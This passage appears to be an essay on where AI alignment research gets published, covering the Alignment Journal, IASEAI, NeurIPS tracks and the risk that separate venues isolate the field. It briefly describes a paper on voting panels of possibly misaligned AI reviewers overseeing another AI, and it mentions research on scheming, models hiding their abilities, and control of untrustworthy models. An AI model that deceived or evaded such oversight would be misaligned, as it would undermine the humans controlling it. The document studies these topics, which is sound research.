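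In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, a reader argued that "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate label. Some of this reader's research is about which kinds of AI would be safe even if their values did not match ours, which is theory but not alignment in the strict sense. Another reader asked about very speculative philosophy and got a discouraging answer, although moral philosophy is on the list of welcome topics. The organisers were also not planning to support replications of experiments, because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope.

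The narrow scope makes qualified reviewers easier to find. Eight editors who know learning theory, decision theory and the mathematics of neural networks can find someone to check a proof in those areas, but might not find a qualified reviewer for a paper on export controls. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel applied similar reasoning to ILIAD, where they preferred topics that no other venue could review substantially better. By that standard, most interpretability papers should go to other venues.

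Researchers whose work does not fit the new journal have several alternatives. IASEAI accepts governance papers and model evaluations, and the mainstream ML conferences accept benchmarks and training methods. AAAI, whose press publishes IASEAI's proceedings, also runs a large general conference. AAAI (2025) devoted a volume to a special track on AI alignment, and the track appears again in AAAI (2026). Alignment papers can therefore get archival publication in a dedicated track at a mainstream conference, so the case for the new journal depends on theoretical work and the quality of its reviews.

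### The editors and the money

The senior editorial board makes all scholarly decisions. Its eight members include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. Seven advisers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, advise on strategy but do not normally handle papers. One critic of the earlier proposal had wanted to wait until enough professors at leading universities could give a journal some standing. The present board largely meets that condition.

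The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, provides in-kind support. The journal is legally a project of Principles of Intelligence, which also runs a research fellowship, and is expected to become an independent nonprofit later.

A commenter on *An Alignment Journal* asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making their evaluations more prestigious. The reply was that company funding wasn't worth the risk or appearance of bias, though the organisers would consider personal gifts from company employees. The journal already has ties to the companies, since Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and the adviser Jacob Tsimerman works at OpenAI. It will need a firm rule against editors handling papers by their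 colleagues, but its policy on conflicts of interest was still undecided in April.

A dedicated journal may also struggle to win the trust of academics outside the field. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel acknowledge that some of them find alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature. When a reader remarked that *An Alignment Journal* seemed to address the LessWrong community more than general academics, the team replied that this was just how they tended to talk and that they would try to sound more conventional. Signed reviews by researchers from established disciplines would probably do more to win over such academics than a change in tone.

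### Since October

MacKinlay and colleagues announced on 22 October 2026 that anyone could now submit. The organisers had previously said that initial submissions would open in April at the earliest. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but say the first ones will take longer.

Around the time the journal opened, its home page listed four papers under review and none published, which is normal for a new journal. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. A critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI had two of its three reviewers, and a proof that capable, general agents must contain a model of their environment had one of two. The other two papers, also theoretical, had none.

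One of those two shows what the journal asks of its reviewers. It concerns a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, that votes on whether another AI may take an action. The authors ask when the panel can approve an action despite *k* objections without leaving the human worse off than under a fixed baseline policy. Their answer is that this is safe exactly when, after removing any *k* reviewers, one can write the human's utility as

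*u*<sub>human</sub> = Σ *λ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>* + *g*,

where the sum runs over the remaining reviewers, every weight *λ<sub>i</sub>* is zero or more, and *g* is never negative for any action the AI could propose. A referee has to check the proof, its extension to long sequences of actions and a further result about reviewers who vote strategically. Few people can do all of that, and the journal had yet to find either of the two it wanted. Four papers at the very start are too few to show a pattern, but finding such people is the service that the journal was set up to provide.

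The journal admitted in its announcement that it could fail, waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck for people chasing status. It promised to publish its turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback is positive. Those figures will show whether it is quick and well liked. To find out whether its decisions are more consistent than NeurIPS's, the editors would have to repeat the two-committee experiment. At $3,000 a paper, a second set of reviewers for 50 papers would cost about $150,000.

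## Do separate venues build the field or isolate it?

A dedicated venue could review papers well and still harm the field if other machine learning researchers stopped reading the papers it published. This worry predates IASEAI and the Alignment Journal. In early 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund (2022) offered prizes for project ideas, and one suggestion was to pay someone to start an academic journal of AI safety. A critic granted that a journal might let academics work on safety without presenting it as something else, but doubted that it would improve reviews. The critic's decisive objection was that a journal might separate safety work from the rest of machine learning, when much of it already appeared at the best conferences.

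### How isolation would happen

The argument that separate venues isolate the field starts from the archival rule. A paper published in the IASEAI proceedings can't also appear in the NeurIPS programme, where researchers who work on other subjects might have seen it. If enough authors choose the dedicated venue, machine learning researchers stop meeting safety work and have less reason to cite it, build on it or learn how to review it. The dedicated venue also draws its reviewers from the people who publish there, who share assumptions about which risks matter and so don't challenge them. Hiring committees elsewhere discount the venue because they don't recognise it. Strong authors then send their best papers to NeurIPS, which makes the committees' low opinion of the venue accurate.

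Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA studies AI safety researchers as a community. At a workshop summarised by Stanford Ethics in Society, Ahmed pointed to the field's close ties with rationalism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). In Ahmed's view, these shared assumptions made the field enviably good at field-building and spreading information, but they may exclude everyone else. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, used the field's own mathematics at the same workshop to argue for wider participation. A system that optimises an incomplete measure of what people want will neglect whatever the measure leaves out, and a group of like-minded people will probably leave out more than a varied group would.

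Ahmed's account supports both sides, since the closeness that makes a field easy to organise also makes it insular. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's fieldwork, which found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. Researchers could do this whether or not the field has its own venues.

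A venue also affects who counts as an expert. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a discipline's boundaries influence whom the public and politicians listen to, especially once journals, conferences and funders have fixed those boundaries. The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope, so if officials came to treat its contents as the whole of alignment research, they could overlook someone who tests deployed models.

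### How a venue could build the field

Supporters describe the opposite loop, in which a separate venue helps the field grow. It starts with a shortage of suitable reviewers, which MacKinlay and Riedel point to in *An alignment journal coming soon*. A venue that finds the right reviewers gives an author useful criticism and a citable publication. The publication helps the author get a post, where they can supervise students and review other people's work, so the pool of reviewers grows. MacKinlay and Riedel also want editing and reviewing for the journal to be "credibly status-accruing".

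A journal should also be easier for outsiders to approach, since a mathematician knows how to submit to one but may never have written a paper for NeurIPS. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* invites work that connects alignment with fields such as statistical physics, social choice theory and moral philosophy. Two of the journal's staff moved into alignment from mathematics. The senior editor Daniel Murfet held a permanent post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne, and the adviser Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026. But both entered the field before the journal existed, so they are weak evidence that outsiders need one.

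The journal has no such route for law and only a narrow one for philosophy. Riedel thinks it is dangerous for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective standards, because even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt it at the start. IASEAI is more open than the journal. *How cause area specific conferences can strengthen the EA* argues that separate AI safety conferences can also attract people who are put off by the field's culture, because they can attend without identifying as effective altruists.

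Specialist reviewing can also happen within existing conferences. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) calls on the major conferences to divide alignment into subareas, each with its own submission track and reviewers. The paper distinguishes three goals that are all called alignment: making a system do its task reliably, preventing it from worsening social problems, and preventing advanced AI from taking over. These goals can conflict, so reviewers with different priorities could disagree about whether a result is progress or harm. For example, training a chatbot to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but a reviewer worried about takeover may object that the same training makes a deceptive system more capable.

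Roytburg and Miller, who want mixed panels of safety and ethics reviewers, would disagree with that remedy. Jha and colleagues call Roytburg and Miller's plans for unifying the safety and ethics literatures premature. Separate reviewer pools seem better for judging whether a paper achieves its aims, and mixed panels for judging whether the work was worth doing. ICML published Jha and colleagues' paper, so at least one mainstream conference will publish an argument about what alignment means.

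### Who works with whom

The starkest measure of separation so far is Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The share rose to 90.7% when the 400 most connected authors were removed, so a few people account for some of the collaboration between the two fields. But the critic of 2022 feared separation between safety and machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's network doesn't measure that, because it includes only safety and ethics papers and so leaves out researchers who work on neither.

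Roytburg and Miller's safety category is also broad. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, compares it with a narrower one, limited to risks from highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27.3% met the narrower definition. Another 31.0% were about the reliability of more ordinary models, and 32.1% had no focus on safety, ethics or reliability at all. Much of the measured gap is therefore between ethics researchers and people who would not call themselves AI safety researchers.

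The new safety venues cannot have caused this gap, because all the papers predate IASEAI's first proceedings. But two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), were running throughout and may have contributed to it.

Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence about citations, but Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. The isolation argument depends on how often general machine learning papers cite safety papers, and whether that rate varies with where the safety paper appeared, but nobody seems to have measured either. IASEAI's proceedings are only five months old, so a comparison would have to wait a year or two.

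In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction will exclude researchers who approach the subject from other directions. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and attacks designed to fool a model. The most common type of risk in the papers was noisy or unusual data. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on making technology safe.

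The review's search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the forums. The review still establishes that many people outside the alignment community publish work that bears on safety, but it did not measure whether they read the community's work or write papers with its members.

### Safety at the mainstream conferences

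Sceptics of separate venues can point out that safety research has grown quickly without them. Silva and Oduro had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences. By their narrow definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the six years, 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. The exact counts are uncertain because a second model often disagreed about whether safety was central to a paper, but that kind of error would not produce a 38-fold rise.

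The growth is uneven, which supports the case for dedicated venues. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of the safety papers. Four topics closer to the outcomes safety researchers fear most (control of untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk) account for 28 papers in total. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers (six of 34) to 0.6% (eight of 1,282), though the number of papers rose slightly.

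The conferences didn't necessarily reject such work. Theorists may not have submitted theirs, and Silva and Oduro had no data on rejected papers. They also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities would go.

The small size of the new venues also limits how much isolation they could cause soon. If the Alignment Journal had taken all eight papers on agent foundations in 2025, the ten conferences would still have had more than 20,000 other papers. IASEAI's 58 items equal less than 5% of that year's mainstream safety papers, and many of them are policy papers that NeurIPS would probably not have published. The first step of the isolation argument, in which authors leave the general conferences, would require dedicated venues many times larger than today's. The later steps don't depend on size, because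 even a small venue can become insular very quickly.

### Fields that founded their own venues

Ethics researchers have had their own conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. FAccT grew from 70 papers in 2020 to 206 in 2025, and AIES from 68 to 238. Mainstream conferences kept publishing ethics papers too. In Silva and Oduro's sample, the share of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. The number of ethics papers at mainstream conferences reached 836 in 2025, but their share of the programme fell to 4.2% because the conferences grew faster than the number of ethics papers.

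Some topics, however, appear mainly at the ethics conferences. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, which suits mathematical treatment. FAccT and AIES also cover governance, accountability and public participation. Machine learning conferences rarely publish work on these topics, so a researcher who attends only NeurIPS will see little of it. More than half of the papers that focus on race appeared at three small ethics conferences that together published 2.5% of all the papers in the sample.

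Sceptics can read this as isolation, while supporters can reply that the social research would not have appeared at NeurIPS anyway. The data can't show which reading is right because they start two years after both conferences began. If safety follows the same course, interpretability and red-teaming papers will stay at their current venues, while governance and the more philosophical theory will appear mostly at dedicated ones.

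Security researchers have their own small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, SaTML, with 130 papers in Roytburg and Miller's data. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's data, which do not include SaTML, published 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on the robustness of language models and agents to attack. Mainstream conferences clearly still publish security work, though neither count tracks individual authors, so some may have moved to SaTML.

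The Reinforcement Learning Conference is the closest model for a journal. Its papers have always appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, which switched to year-round submission on 29 October 2026. The editors aim to decide on each paper within eight weeks. If a paper is accepted before a cut-off, probably around May 2027, its authors will present it at the next conference. The editors expect to keep more institutional knowledge than the conference's chairs did, because the chairs changed every year.

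This arrangement gives authors both careful review and a live audience. The Alignment Journal can't yet offer both, although its sister project ILIAD already runs conferences. Nobody seems to have counted whether reinforcement learning researchers now submit fewer papers to NeurIPS and ICML. Even if they do, they risk less than alignment theorists would, because reinforcement learning was an established part of machine learning long before it had its own conference.

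### Meeting next door

Some organisers bring safety researchers together without taking papers from other venues. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a series of Alignment Workshops. Its page on the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) lists earlier ones in San Francisco and in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna and New Orleans, which each hosted NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR between 2023 and 2025. FAR.AI also held a workshop in Seoul in 2026, the year ICML met there. People who travel to one of these conferences can attend the workshop as well.

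The London workshop in March brought together researchers from industry, academia and government to discuss subjects such as evaluations, interpretability and governance. It was off the record by default, which lets employees of rival companies speak more freely. It also means that people who were not there learn little, and junior participants leave with contacts but no publication.

Smaller gatherings take place inside the conferences. In *ML Safety Social*, Mazeika and Krueger invited people at ICLR 2024 to meet and talk about topics such as robustness and interpretability. They reported that similar events in 2023 had drawn more than 200 people at once at NeurIPS and more than 150 at ICML. Tamirisa and Bharathi offered a ninety-minute version at ICLR 2025, also titled *ML Safety Social*. Curious researchers can easily drop in on these events, so they reduce isolation better than a separate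 workshop does, but they don't improve the quality of reviews.

A journal can also reach a mainstream audience through a conference, as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* will through the journal track at NeurIPS in December 2026. The Alignment Journal has not published any papers yet, but if NeurIPS ever included it in the track, an author could have a paper reviewed by specialists and present it as a poster at NeurIPS.

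### One researcher, three papers

Suppose a junior researcher has written an impossibility theorem about overseeing AI systems, an evaluation of whether current models hide their abilities, and a proposal for licensing large training runs. Under the latest rules, these are the main options:

| | NeurIPS | IASEAI | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility theorem | Main track, as theory | Eligible, in ten pages | Eligible; the editors want more such results |
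| Model evaluation | Evaluations and datasets track | Eligible | Desk rejection, unless it adds a theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Governance proposal | Position paper track | Eligible | Review unlikely |

The author has to choose a NeurIPS track carefully, because NeurIPS doesn't let authors switch tracks or submit the same paper to two (NeurIPS, 2026). The position track takes papers that argue for what should be done (NeurIPS, 2026), and its chairs want to broaden what they accept. They also promised faster decisions, after late ones in 2025 made authors miss deadlines elsewhere (NeurIPS, 2026). Under ICLR's rule on qualified reviewers, a newcomer without a qualified co-author could submit only one of the three papers.

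The theorem presents the real dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that NeurIPS accepts it and *q* the chance that the journal does, and let *V* and *v* be what each publication is worth to the author's career. A rejected paper can go to the other venue, so the expected values are

NeurIPS first: *pV* + (1 − *p*)*qv*

Journal first: *qv* + (1 − *q*)*pV*

If the two decisions are independent, the difference is *pq*(*V* − *v*). Trying NeurIPS first is better whenever a NeurIPS paper is worth more, but the gain may be small. If *p* is 25%, about the rate at NeurIPS in 2025, and *q* is 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain is one eighth of *V* − *v*. The author must also wait for the annual deadline and then about twenty weeks for a decision. Someone who needs a publication soon, or wants an expert to check the proof, could sensibly start with the journal.

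An author who hopes to publish in both also has to submit to NeurIPS first, because the journal considers extended conference papers but NeurIPS won't take a theorem the journal has already published. This is awkward for the journal's editors, because authors who care most about mainstream recognition will send them papers NeurIPS has rejected. The older journal for artificial general intelligence got its poor reputation in much the same way.

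A dedicated venue has less to offer the evaluation paper. NeurIPS has a track for this kind of work, and a machine learning department will recognise the name. IASEAI makes sense mainly if the author wants policymakers in the audience. A dedicated venue suits the governance proposal better. A law school or a ministry may care little about NeurIPS, so the author gives up almost nothing by choosing IASEAI or AIES.

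Nobody seems to have measured how hiring committees weigh a paper from either new venue. The critic of 2022 guessed that journals count for a hundred times less than conferences in machine learning, which is surely an exaggeration. Mathematics and philosophy departments hire largely on journal articles, so once the Alignment Journal has a reputation, a paper in it might help a candidate there more than a NeurIPS paper would. Until then, the journal is a safer choice for a tenured mathematician than for a doctoral student who wants a job in machine learning.
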